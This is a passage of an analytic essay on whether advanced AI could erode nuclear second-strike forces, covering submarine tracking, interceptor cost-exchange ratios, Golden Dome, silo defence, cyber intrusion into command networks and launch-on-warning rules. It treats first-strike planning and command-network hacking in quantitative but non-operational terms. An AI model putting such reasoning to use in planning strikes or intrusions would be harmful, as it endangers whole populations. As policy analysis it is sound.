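Moving the boats closer to home was the quicker response, but it still depended on the slow development of a longer-range missile. From 1973, new Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, where the rest of the navy could protect the boats. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes says that American intelligence took about eight years to recognise that the Soviet Navy had turned to defending its missile submarines.

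The move made tracking harder but did not end it. The US Navy towed long listening arrays behind ships and developed sensors it could place around Soviet home waters at short notice. It also reportedly tapped undersea cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing of patrols. Its attack submarines could still follow a Soviet boat from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

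The Soviet Union took longer to build quieter submarines. American engineers expected the Delta class to be much quieter than its predecessors, but found in 1976 that it was not. The first markedly quieter Soviet attack submarine entered service in 1978, six years after the CIA's 1972 assessment. A class roughly as quiet as American boats followed in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the assessment. Soviet missile submarines were still noisier than the best Soviet attack submarines at the end of the Cold War.

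Soviet submarines were noisy only partly because of ignorance. The Soviet Navy also had to persuade shipyards under other ministries to accept the cost of quieting, and the country acquired foreign machine tools to make better propellers. The US Navy had a similar problem in the 1960s, when one new submarine was surprisingly loud because of many small faults in suppliers' parts. AI could help engineers design quieter machinery and trace such faults, but it would have helped the Soviets less with reluctant shipyards and imprecise tools.

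Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts accept. Their evidence shows that the United States could follow many Soviet submarines for long periods, and Soviet efforts to protect the submarines suggest that Moscow took the danger seriously. However, much of the detail remains secret, and some of the most striking testimony comes from people who took part in the tracking effort. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

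### Fleets that start from weakness

The United States has the strongest starting position. Its Ohio-class missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and they have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet, but its older ones are easier to find.

China starts from the weakest position of the three, though it is unclear how weak. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged that China's Type 094 missile submarine was easier to detect than Russian attack submarines first built in the 1980s. Chinese sources say that later versions are quieter, and American specialists wrote in 2023 that China was close to producing world-class nuclear submarines. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese submarines were quiet enough that the United States could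 not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. He concluded that the US Navy should follow every one from the start of its patrol.

The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but 50 in service in 2022. Assigning ten to Chinese missile submarines and ten to Russian ones, as in Stefanick's example, would use 40 per cent of the 2022 force. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would also need attack submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its own carriers.

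China can therefore protect its submarines a good deal better even before it has quieter ones. Seabed sensors, decoys and aircraft near its ports would make it riskier to follow a noisy boat, and the attacker would need another follower for each additional boat at sea. But these defenses would give little protection to a submarine that left home waters, so a noisy fleet would have to stay near home, where the attacker would expect to find it.

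## More missiles, harder shelters and new delivery systems against interceptors

A hidden weapon that survives the first strike still has to get past the attacker's interceptors, and silos can't be hidden at all. In both cases the defender has to build many countermeasures, whether missiles, decoys or shelters. Premise 3, that AI can improve a countermeasure for each kind of force, therefore depends largely on what they cost.

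### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio, an idea from Cold War arguments about missile defence, is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a defender can add a missile for $1 million, and an attacker needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The ratio is 10, so the attacker can't win by buying interceptors unless it is far richer. Pimpale then supposes that an attacker with much better AI can build interceptors for $100,000 while the defender's missiles still cost $1 million. The ratio drops to 0.1, and the attacker can afford to buy enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survive its first strike.

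This example assumes a larger cost reduction than Pimpale forecasts. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but here the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, and the two sides would break even.

The argument also depends on one side's costs falling much further than the other's. If both fall tenfold, a missile costs $100,000, an interceptor costs $1 million, and the ratio is still 10. With equally good AI, the ratio improves for the attacker only if AI cuts the cost of interceptors by a larger proportion than the cost of missiles and decoys. If AI cuts design costs tenfold but leaves production costs unchanged, and design is 70 per cent of an interceptor's price and 30 per cent of a missile's, the ratio falls from 10 to about 5. Even if the interceptor's price were all design and the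 missile's all production, the ratio would fall only to 1.

A successful first strike changes the ratio more than that. Suppose the attacker fires one $1 million missile at each of 20 defending missiles and destroys 19. The defender has spent $20 million to get one missile into the air. The attacker has spent $20 million on the strike and $10 million on an interceptor, so the ratio is 1.5. Without the strike, interceptors would have to be almost seven times cheaper to produce the same ratio.

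### Interceptors on the ground and decoys in space

Real prices are higher on both sides. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, puts the cost of a new intercontinental missile at about $20 million and that of an existing American interceptor at about $70 million. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, in Alaska and California. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it in space. Crews would fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead, so 44 could engage only 8 to 11 objects.

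Decoys can use up interceptors quickly. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender can also enclose the warhead in a balloon to make it resemble the decoys. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

Pimpale forecasts that AI could help lower the price of an interceptor to about $3 million. The table shows the cost of stopping one single-warhead missile if the defender fires four kill vehicles at each object and the decoys cost almost nothing.

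| Case | Kill vehicles needed | Cost to the attacker | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million interceptor, no decoys | 4 | $280 million | 14 |
| $70 million interceptor, ten decoys | 44 | $3.1 billion | 154 |
| $3 million interceptor, ten decoys | 44 | $132 million | 6.6 |
| $3 million interceptor with ten kill vehicles, ten decoys | 44 | $13 million | 0.7 |
| As above, but the missile costs $2 million | 44 | $13 million | 6.6 |

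Ten good decoys help the defender half as much as the fall in an interceptor's price from $70 million to $3 million helps the attacker. The attacker gains the advantage only if each interceptor also carries ten kill vehicles, and loses it if AI also makes the defender's missiles ten times cheaper.

Only part of Pimpale's price cut comes from AI. He thinks an efficient company could already build the interceptor for about a quarter of the present price, and that AI could then make it roughly six times cheaper. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that he expects AI to do little to make cheaper. The combined price of an interceptor and its silo falls from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four. Counting the silo raises the ratio of 0.7 in the table to about 5. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to spread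 the cost of construction.

There is still a reasonable case that AI would reduce the cost of interceptors more than that of missiles. Interceptors depend heavily on software and sensors, and governments have bought them in small numbers, so each one carries a large share of the development cost. The next American model will cost more than half a billion dollars per interceptor when the whole programme is included. Missiles are an older technology that several states already produce in quantity. But this advantage shrinks once the attacker orders thousands of missiles. AI that made interceptors cheap would probably also make decoys more convincing.

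### Stopping dozens of warheads instead of a thousand

A first strike leaves the attacker fewer warheads to intercept, and how many interceptors that saves depends on how often each one hits. Pimpale puts the chance that one American interceptor stops a warhead at 55 per cent. If the shots are independent and there are no decoys, the attacker needs seven shots at each of 30 warheads, or 210 in total, for roughly a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Against 1,000 warheads it needs about 12 shots at each, or 12,000 in total. The number of interceptors grows faster than the number of warheads because the attacker must fire more shots at each warhead to keep the same chance of stopping them all.

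Pimpale adds that the survivors would probably be scattered and poorly coordinated, with little ability to attack the satellites and radars that guide the interceptors. He thinks it highly likely that improved interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If the missiles carried no decoys, stopping them at today's success rate would take about 3,200 kill vehicles, which is plausible if hundreds of interceptors carry ten or more each. If they carried ten convincing decoys for every warhead, it would take about 35,000.

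He proposes using lasers to tell decoy balloons from warheads. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a balloon off course but barely move a warhead. AI could speed up the laser's development, since engineers can test most of it on the ground. The defender could respond with heavier decoys, but its missiles would then carry fewer warheads.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, are much more sceptical. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack, and they warn that smaller attacks are also hard to stop. These include "a ragged retaliation", meaning whatever a state can still launch after being struck. A single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Lamb and Grego don't expect the present American system, in the next 15 years, to cope reliably with more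 than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures. They also led the American Physical Society study, so the two assessments are not independent.

### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

The attacker can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engines are still burning. The missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit stops all the warheads. But the interceptor must be close enough to reach it in time. For a large country, that means putting interceptors in orbit, where at any moment most of them are too far away over other parts of the Earth.

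The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors in orbit would keep enough within reach of North Korean missiles launched together from one place.

| Missile | Launched together | Interceptors fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled, burns for 289 seconds | 1 | 400 | 500 |
| Liquid-fuelled, burns for 289 seconds | 10 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
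| Solid-fuelled, burns for about 170 seconds | 1 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Solid-fuelled, burns for about 170 seconds | 10 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum numbers. They would be enough only if every interceptor worked and North Korea used no countermeasures, and even then Alaska and some northern American cities would be undefended.

At the study's prices, each interceptor would cost about $19 million to $32 million to build and put in orbit. Each missile added to a salvo would cost North Korea about $20 million, and defending against it would cost the United States roughly 1,000 times as much. Pimpale instead estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, with $100,000 for the interceptor and the same for launch. He bases the interceptor figure on a 1988 estimate of roughly $1 million each in today's money, which he expects AI and mass production to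 cut to about a tenth.

Launch prices have fallen sharply, so the cost of the interceptor is more uncertain. Analysts cited in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reached the same view. Pimpale's interceptor weighs about a tonne. The American Physical Society reports that SpaceX planned to spend about $3 million per tonne to build and launch satellites for Starlink, the largest mass-produced satellite network. Pimpale's price is a fifteenth of that, even though the interceptor must also chase and hit a missile.

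Even at $200,000 each, whether space-based interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop depends on whether the defender's surviving missiles fire together or one at a time. Stopping one more solid-fuelled missile in the same salvo takes another 1,600 to 3,600 interceptors, which cost $320 million to $720 million, or 16 to 36 times the price of the missile. A missile launched four minutes after the others uses up only one interceptor, which costs far less than the missile, because the satellites keep moving and new ones arrive overhead in about 200 seconds.

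A submarine has all its missiles in one place, but if it launched one a minute, as Pimpale assumes, it would launch only three or four in 200 seconds. Crews of scattered mobile launchers would need a common order to fire together. Keeping launchers or submarines close together would make a salvo easier, but would also make them easier to find.

### The state of Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including from Russia and China. The resulting programme is called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of that is the purchase cost, and space-based interceptors make up about 70 per cent of it. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space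 At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, CBO's version has 7,800 of these interceptors and can engage only ten targets at once. Buying the interceptors would therefore cost about $70 billion for each missile the system could engage at once.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he objects that outside groups take the cost of an old system and multiply it. The objection may be fair, but outsiders can't check it. CBO says the Pentagon has refused to brief it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

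In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower plan than the one in the president's order. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology. Twelve contractors for the space-based interceptors have passed their first ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. But the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve $18 billion the president had requested for 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without the additional funding.

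A missile defense that can't stop a full Russian or Chinese attack could still matter to both countries. WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* reports that the Congressional Budget Office sized its version of the system for a full attack by a regional power or a small one by Russia or China, and expects a full Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm it. But after a largely successful US first strike on China, any Chinese retaliation would also be small. The American Physical Society notes that the interceptors the United States planned to have on land and at sea would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive such a strike.

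China and Russia would have time to respond. The American Physical Society expects a space-based system to take a decade or more to design and build, which fits Golden Dome's schedule of 2025 to 2035. Pimpale thinks AI could cut construction to three to five years, but he accepts that mass production depends on practical knowledge that AI may not supply, and that nobody could disguise a deployment this large. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, predicts that AI will eventually overcome many states' nuclear deterrents, but argues that even three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

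### More warheads and faster missiles

Loading more warheads onto existing missiles is probably the quickest response, if the defender has warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. It needs no new factory and little help from AI. It creates more targets for interceptors that strike after the warheads separate, but it doesn't help against interceptors that hit the missile before then. It also means the defender loses more warheads each time a silo or submarine is destroyed.

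Building more missiles helps against both kinds of interceptor. Pimpale agrees that this would work in the short term, since the technology is well understood and even a state without advanced AI can mass-produce missiles. He expects it to fail later, if an attacker with better AI can add interceptors more cheaply than the defender can add missiles.

A missile that burns faster gives a space-based interceptor less time. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) model the number of interceptors an attacker needs. The time available is the missile's burn time minus the release time, which is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. For missiles launched from a small area, the number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to

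1 ÷ (burn time − release time)².

Russia's mobile Topol missile burns for 186 seconds. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that a missile with one warhead could burn for only 100 seconds. With a release time of 45 seconds, the attacker would need 6.6 times as many interceptors against the faster-burning missile.

Automated detection and command could help the attacker by shortening the release time. If AI cut it from 45 seconds to 15, the attacker would need about a third fewer interceptors against the Topol. But if the defender also switched to the 100-second missile, the attacker would still need almost three times as many as before. Fifteen seconds leaves no time for a person to decide, so the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch.

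The defender's answer is stronger but will probably take longer, because a new missile has to be designed, flight-tested and produced, while faster automation is largely software. The fast missile also carries less, so the defender gives up some of the warheads and decoys that would help against interceptors later in the flight. An attacker with both kinds of interceptor can therefore force a compromise that neither kind would require alone.

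### Silos, shelters and better accuracy

As a rule of thumb, halving a warhead's typical miss distance is as effective against a buried silo as making the warhead eight times more powerful. To offset that improvement, the silo would have to withstand about eight times as much pressure, and no amount of concrete would protect a silo inside the crater.

Pimpale thinks AI could improve guidance a great deal, because much of the remaining work is in signal processing and software. AI can't strengthen concrete nearly as much. But attackers have already made most of the gains that better guidance can bring against silos. If a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, some of the failures will come from faulty missiles, which better guidance won't fix. Pimpale expects further accuracy to matter more politically, because smaller warheads could destroy the same silos with far less fallout.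 He estimates that deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to consider a strike.

Very deep sites protect commanders better than they protect missiles, because an attacker could trap the missiles inside. AI could help plan a tunnel, but construction time would still depend mainly on excavation.

Building more silos works better than building stronger ones, because the attacker needs about two warheads for each silo. AI does little to speed up silo construction, but the attacker also needs time to produce the extra warheads and missiles. Lighter shelters are much quicker to build. Pimpale estimates that a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric within weeks or months, hiding its mobile launchers from radar and cameras. An attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust leaking from the covered roads,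 and the defender might then switch to electric launchers or sealed tunnels. Each step costs the defender more, and its launchers eventually lose the ability to use ordinary roads, which was the reason for having them.

The defender can also use interceptors as a countermeasure, to guard its own silos. This is much easier than the attacker's task of protecting cities, where stopping half of the incoming warheads would achieve very little. Suppose the attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. About 4 silos survive. If the defender's interceptors stop half of the warheads, about 36 survive, nine times as many.

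The attacker would need six warheads for each silo to get the number of survivors back down to about 4 or 5. For China's 350 new silos that is 2,100 warheads, well above the 1,420 attributed to American forces in 2022. Short-range interceptors are well suited to defending silos because they can wait until the atmosphere has stripped away the light decoys, and they need to protect only a small area. So if AI makes interceptors cheap for both sides, the defender may gain more. Neither Russia nor China has deployed such a system at scale. According to Pimpale, Russia's system covers only Moscow, and China has no publicly known nationwide system.

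### Gliders, torpedoes and cruise missiles

A hypersonic glider flies too low for the interceptors in Alaska and California, but it rides an ordinary missile for the first few minutes, when a space-based interceptor could hit it. Gliders are also heavy, and Pimpale notes that Russia's Sarmat missile can carry either 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangard gliders.

Gliders are the better choice only if each is more than 5.3 times as likely as an ordinary warhead to get through. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of ordinary warheads, 1.6 of the 16 arrive on average, so each glider would need at least a 53 per cent chance. If interceptors stop 99 per cent, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough. Gliders therefore make sense only against interceptors much better than today's. AI can help design their shape and flight controls, but the defender still has to test them in flight.

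Pimpale thinks near-term defences could handle the few gliders that would survive a first strike. The United States is developing satellites to track them and an interceptor to hit them as they glide. But that interceptor would operate from ships and protect only a limited area, so the attacker would have to place defences around every major city.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, avoids missile interceptors. Russia claims a top speed of 100 knots, at which it would take about 54 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. Slow retaliation can still deter an attack, but two days would give the attacker time to search for the torpedo. Pimpale considers Poseidon a minor threat because its performance is unverified, it can strike only coasts, and sonar and ordinary torpedoes could defend the most valuable ones. He also expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines that carry it,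 though Russia might place some of the torpedoes on the seabed.

Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range. It could take off from deep inside Russia and approach from an unexpected direction, but existing air defences can shoot down slow cruise missiles if they detect them in time.

A few torpedoes or cruise missiles are useful mainly because they force the attacker to buy coastal sonar and low-altitude radar on top of its ballistic missile defenses. They would not replace a fleet of missile submarines. The strategy could also strain a defender with few engineers, since each new weapon needs its own development and testing. AI could help most with that work, by letting the same engineers work on several designs at once.

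### How rivals answered American interceptors

The United States began serious work on stopping intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s, with a system called Nike Zeus. Its planners expected a few dozen Soviet missiles. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds, and each Nike Zeus radar dish could track only one missile at a time. Its successor, Nike-X, had much better radar and very fast short-range interceptors, but defending a large city might have required several batteries.

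In 1967 the Johnson administration cut the plan back to a thin defence aimed mainly at China's small force. A later cut limited it to protecting American missile silos. Only one site became fully operational, in 1975, and it shut down in 1976 after Congress withdrew the money.

The Soviet Union had therefore deployed hundreds of missiles about ten years before the first American site was ready. By the earlier formula, it had a margin of a decade and no window of vulnerability. The case shows how much easier it is to build more of a weapon already in production than to complete a national defence against it. It doesn't show how quickly the Soviet Union could have responded to interceptors alone, because it would probably have built many of those missiles anyway to match the American arsenal.

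Russia and China took longer to respond to the present American system. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both sides' defences, and its new interceptors became operational in 2004. The American Physical Society describes Russia's Sarmat, Avangard, Poseidon and Burevestnik as responses to American missile defence. China reportedly tested a glider on an orbital path in the summer of 2021, and by then it also appeared to be building hundreds of silos. China's response became visible about 17 years after the interceptors became operational.

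The delay made little difference to Russia, because 44 interceptors could not have stopped even one submarine's warheads. China was more exposed, because if a first strike had left it with only a handful of missiles and no good decoys, the interceptors might have engaged all of them. China may also have built the silos in response to more accurate American warheads, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay was in responding to interceptors. Silos are a simple technology, and most of the 17 years probably passed before China's leaders decided to build them, so faster design would not have saved that time.

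## Protecting command links and changing launch rules

A missile that survives a first strike is useless to the defender if its crew never receives an order to fire. The defender can protect that order largely with software and change the rules for giving it largely by government decision, so it has little to build. Premise 3, that AI can improve a countermeasure for each kind of force, should therefore be easiest to satisfy here.

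### What a delay is worth

A nuclear command network tells leaders whether an attack is under way, lets them consult and choose a response, and carries their order to the crews. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for the American network. The network must always deliver the president's order, whatever the damage, and never allow a launch by accident or without that order. Measures that make delivery more certain often make a mistaken launch more likely.

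The command network has several backups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), warning of an attack comes from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, and aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that states send orders on different frequencies and use different software for different links. An attacker therefore has to block every route to stop an order from reaching a crew.

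Delay does the most harm to missiles in silos. Pimpale lists what must happen before they can escape an attack: sensors detect it, the warning reaches the leaders, they decide, the order reaches the crews, and the missiles launch and fly clear. All of this must happen during the attacking missile's flight, which takes about 30 minutes between the United States and Russia or China. Ground radars give only about 15 minutes' warning. Suppose leaders wait for radar to confirm what the satellites detected, take 8 minutes to decide, and need another 4 to get the missiles away. They would have 3 minutes to spare, so they could lose the whole silo force if a delay lasted five minutes.

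The same five minutes hardly matter to a submarine, which can retaliate days later. The delay helps only an attacker that is already close to finding the submarine.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Intruders often enter a network through a software flaw, which the owner can fix with a patch, a small correction to the program. AI now finds such flaws very quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and that several were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by July the partners had found at least 129,000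 verified flaws of all kinds. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-step attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list in early November. Over the previous eight weeks, the list had gained about 215 findings a day but only one fix every four days.

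Those numbers probably make the backlog look worse than it is. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the list of fixes may well be incomplete. Some findings are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. VulnCheck knows of only 2 of the 442 flaws being used in real attacks.

Schneier (2026) denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, an attacker and a defender could easily have equally good tools. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, US Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier, including Chinese ones.

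Companies repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source code. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. Like these companies, a military controls its own software, but much of its command software runs on old, isolated equipment, and a bad patch could block a real order. AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, as The Hacker News points out, so they need testing before installation.

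### Who gains when both sides have the tool

The formula for the window of vulnerability also applies to software. Writing a patch counts as design time, and testing and installing it counts as building time. In a hypothetical case, both sides find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 12 months to turn it into a working intrusion. The defender needs two weeks to write a patch and six months to test and install it, so it finishes more than five months before the attacker.

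If AI makes the attacker's work and the writing of the patch ten times faster, the attacker is ready in about five weeks, but the defender still needs six months. The defender loses a comfortable margin and is exposed for almost five months, even though both sides have the same AI.

The defender can shorten that window by using AI to speed up testing, or avoid it by finding flaws before a system enters service. The United States will have many chances to do this, since it expects to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising its command network from 2025 through 2034. But the replacement for its main airborne command centre is not due until the mid to late 2030s. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems brings greater speed and resilience but also creates new weaknesses.

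The attacker also has a testing problem, which AI may not solve. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker can't try an intrusion on the real network, because the trial might look like the start of a first strike. It has to practise on a model, which is only as good as its knowledge of how the network works, and that is a closely guarded secret. The defender can test the real network. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, shows that the United States measures the reliability of its command procedures and uses the result in its war planning. American law also requires a yearly assessment of how well the network would withstand a cyberattack.

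An intruder may also have to stay hidden for years. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, the intruder has a 29 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years. If AI doubles the monthly chance to 10 per cent, that falls to 8 per cent. The attacker's AI might hide the intruder better, but if the intruder were found, the attacker would lose more than its access. Pimpale thinks AI gives an attacker its most direct leverage over command software, but that success there is the hardest to guarantee, partly because a defender that detects a probe may raise its alert.

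Separate networks make an attack harder. Suppose orders can travel over four networks with different software, and the attacker has found three usable flaws in each. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the defender has fixed any given flaw, the attacker can still get into all four networks 59 per cent of the time. If the chance of a fix is 80 per cent, the attacker succeeds only 6 per cent of the time. But at that same 80 per cent, the attacker succeeds 49 per cent of the time if all four networks run the same software with the same three flaws. A simple radio link with no software to attack could still carry the order if all four networks failed.

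Equally capable AI on both sides could therefore expose individual systems more often without giving an attacker enough confidence to start a nuclear war. This depends largely on whether governments look for flaws that several systems share. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new safety reviews that take account of AI. These reviews would cost little compared with a new submarine.

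### Rules that can change in days

A defender that learns it is exposed can also change how it uses the weapons it already has. The mildest step is to raise the alert level by moving mobile launchers out of their garrisons, sending more submarines to sea and preparing bomber crews to take off. This needs no AI, and much of it can happen within days if the crews are trained and the submarines are fit to sail.

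Launching on warning can have an even larger effect. CSIS expects no more than two or three of China's silo missiles to survive an American strike in 2035 if China waits for the warheads to land. If China launched missiles from even a tenth of its 350 new silos in time, 35 would escape the strike.

But a country can change its launch rule in days only if it already has the warning equipment. China has spent years building warning satellites and large radars, and Pimpale quotes a Chinese military document that allows a launch after China has confirmed an attack but before the warheads arrive. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing its border. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, but a 1981 directive said the country would not rely on it, and a White House official said in 1997 that the policy was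 to wait for actual detonations. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would probably wait for at least one detonation. Launching on warning also offers little protection against weapons that arrive before leaders can decide.

Other rules protect against the loss of the leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain, he or she opens the letter, which may order retaliation. An attacker that stops the government from sending orders therefore can't know whether it has prevented retaliation.

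Russia's Cold War-era Perimeter system has a similar purpose, but accounts differ on how automatic it was. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it judged that an attack had destroyed the leadership. Horowitz (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, in most accounts, the system first tried to contact the General Staff and gave local commanders authority to launch only if nobody answered. Pimpale also believes that people would have made the final decision. A retired Soviet general recalled that Moscow briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

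Britain's letters and the less automatic version of Perimeter have an advantage over launching on warning because they give leaders a reason to wait. A president who expects others to retaliate even if the capital is destroyed has less need to act on an uncertain radar report.

### False alarms and accidents

Each of these rules has drawbacks. From around 1960 the United States kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Several crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, and the flights ended after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

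Launching on warning adds the danger of launching in response to a false alarm. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and leaders briefly suspected Soviet jamming. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a telephone warning that hundreds of missiles were approaching. He learned that the alarm was false about a minute before he planned to call Carter. The cause was either an exercise tape or a faulty computer chip, depending on the account. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

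A second kind of sensor can expose an error like the one in 1983. It helps less when the fault is in the computers that handle data from both sensors, as it apparently was in 1980.

A crisis makes false alarms much more dangerous, even if they don't become more common. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and produces one serious false alarm every 4,000 days, or about 11 years. In peacetime, if the daily chance of an attack is one in 10 million, only about one alarm in 2,500 is real. In a severe crisis, if the daily chance rises to one in 1,000, four alarms in five are real, so leaders would have good reason to believe an alarm even though one in five would be false.

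If better AI made false alarms ten times rarer, leaders in the same crisis would be wrong only about one time in forty. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify data. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think.

However, nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. People may also trust it too much. Horowitz describes an experiment in which people who monitored a system without an automated aid did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command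 and Control* warns that AI in the wider systems that inform leaders could create the same false confidence.

Delegation carries a different risk because more people can wrongly launch a weapon. If ten commanders can each launch without further orders, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the combined risk is about one in 1,000 a year. Britain's letters reduce this risk because they apply only after the country appears to have been destroyed, and a hidden submarine has time to check whether it has. A long communications failure could still make this harder for the commander to judge.

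Horowitz argues that states with little confidence in their second strike are the most likely to accept such risks, and names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. These states might also see automation as a bargaining advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, and militaries want systems that work. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement rules out a fully automatic launch, but it still allows a person to order one in a hurry.

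### Whether the defender has kept pace

If keeping pace means only that enough weapons would reach the attacker, changing the launch rules can fully achieve it. It can also make a deliberate first strike less tempting. In the earlier example, a leader who expected to lose 20 cities if the enemy attacked first, and 2 if he struck first himself, would do better to strike if the chance of an enemy attack was above 10 per cent. If the enemy's policy of launching on warning raised the expected loss from striking first to 15 cities, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

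But the defender may have traded a risk of deliberate attack for a risk of accidental war. Suppose launching on warning adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year. The policy then makes nuclear war less likely only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than one in 1,000. Nobody can measure either number well, and a government that has just discovered a weakness in its forces will probably focus more on the risk of attack than on the risk of an accident.

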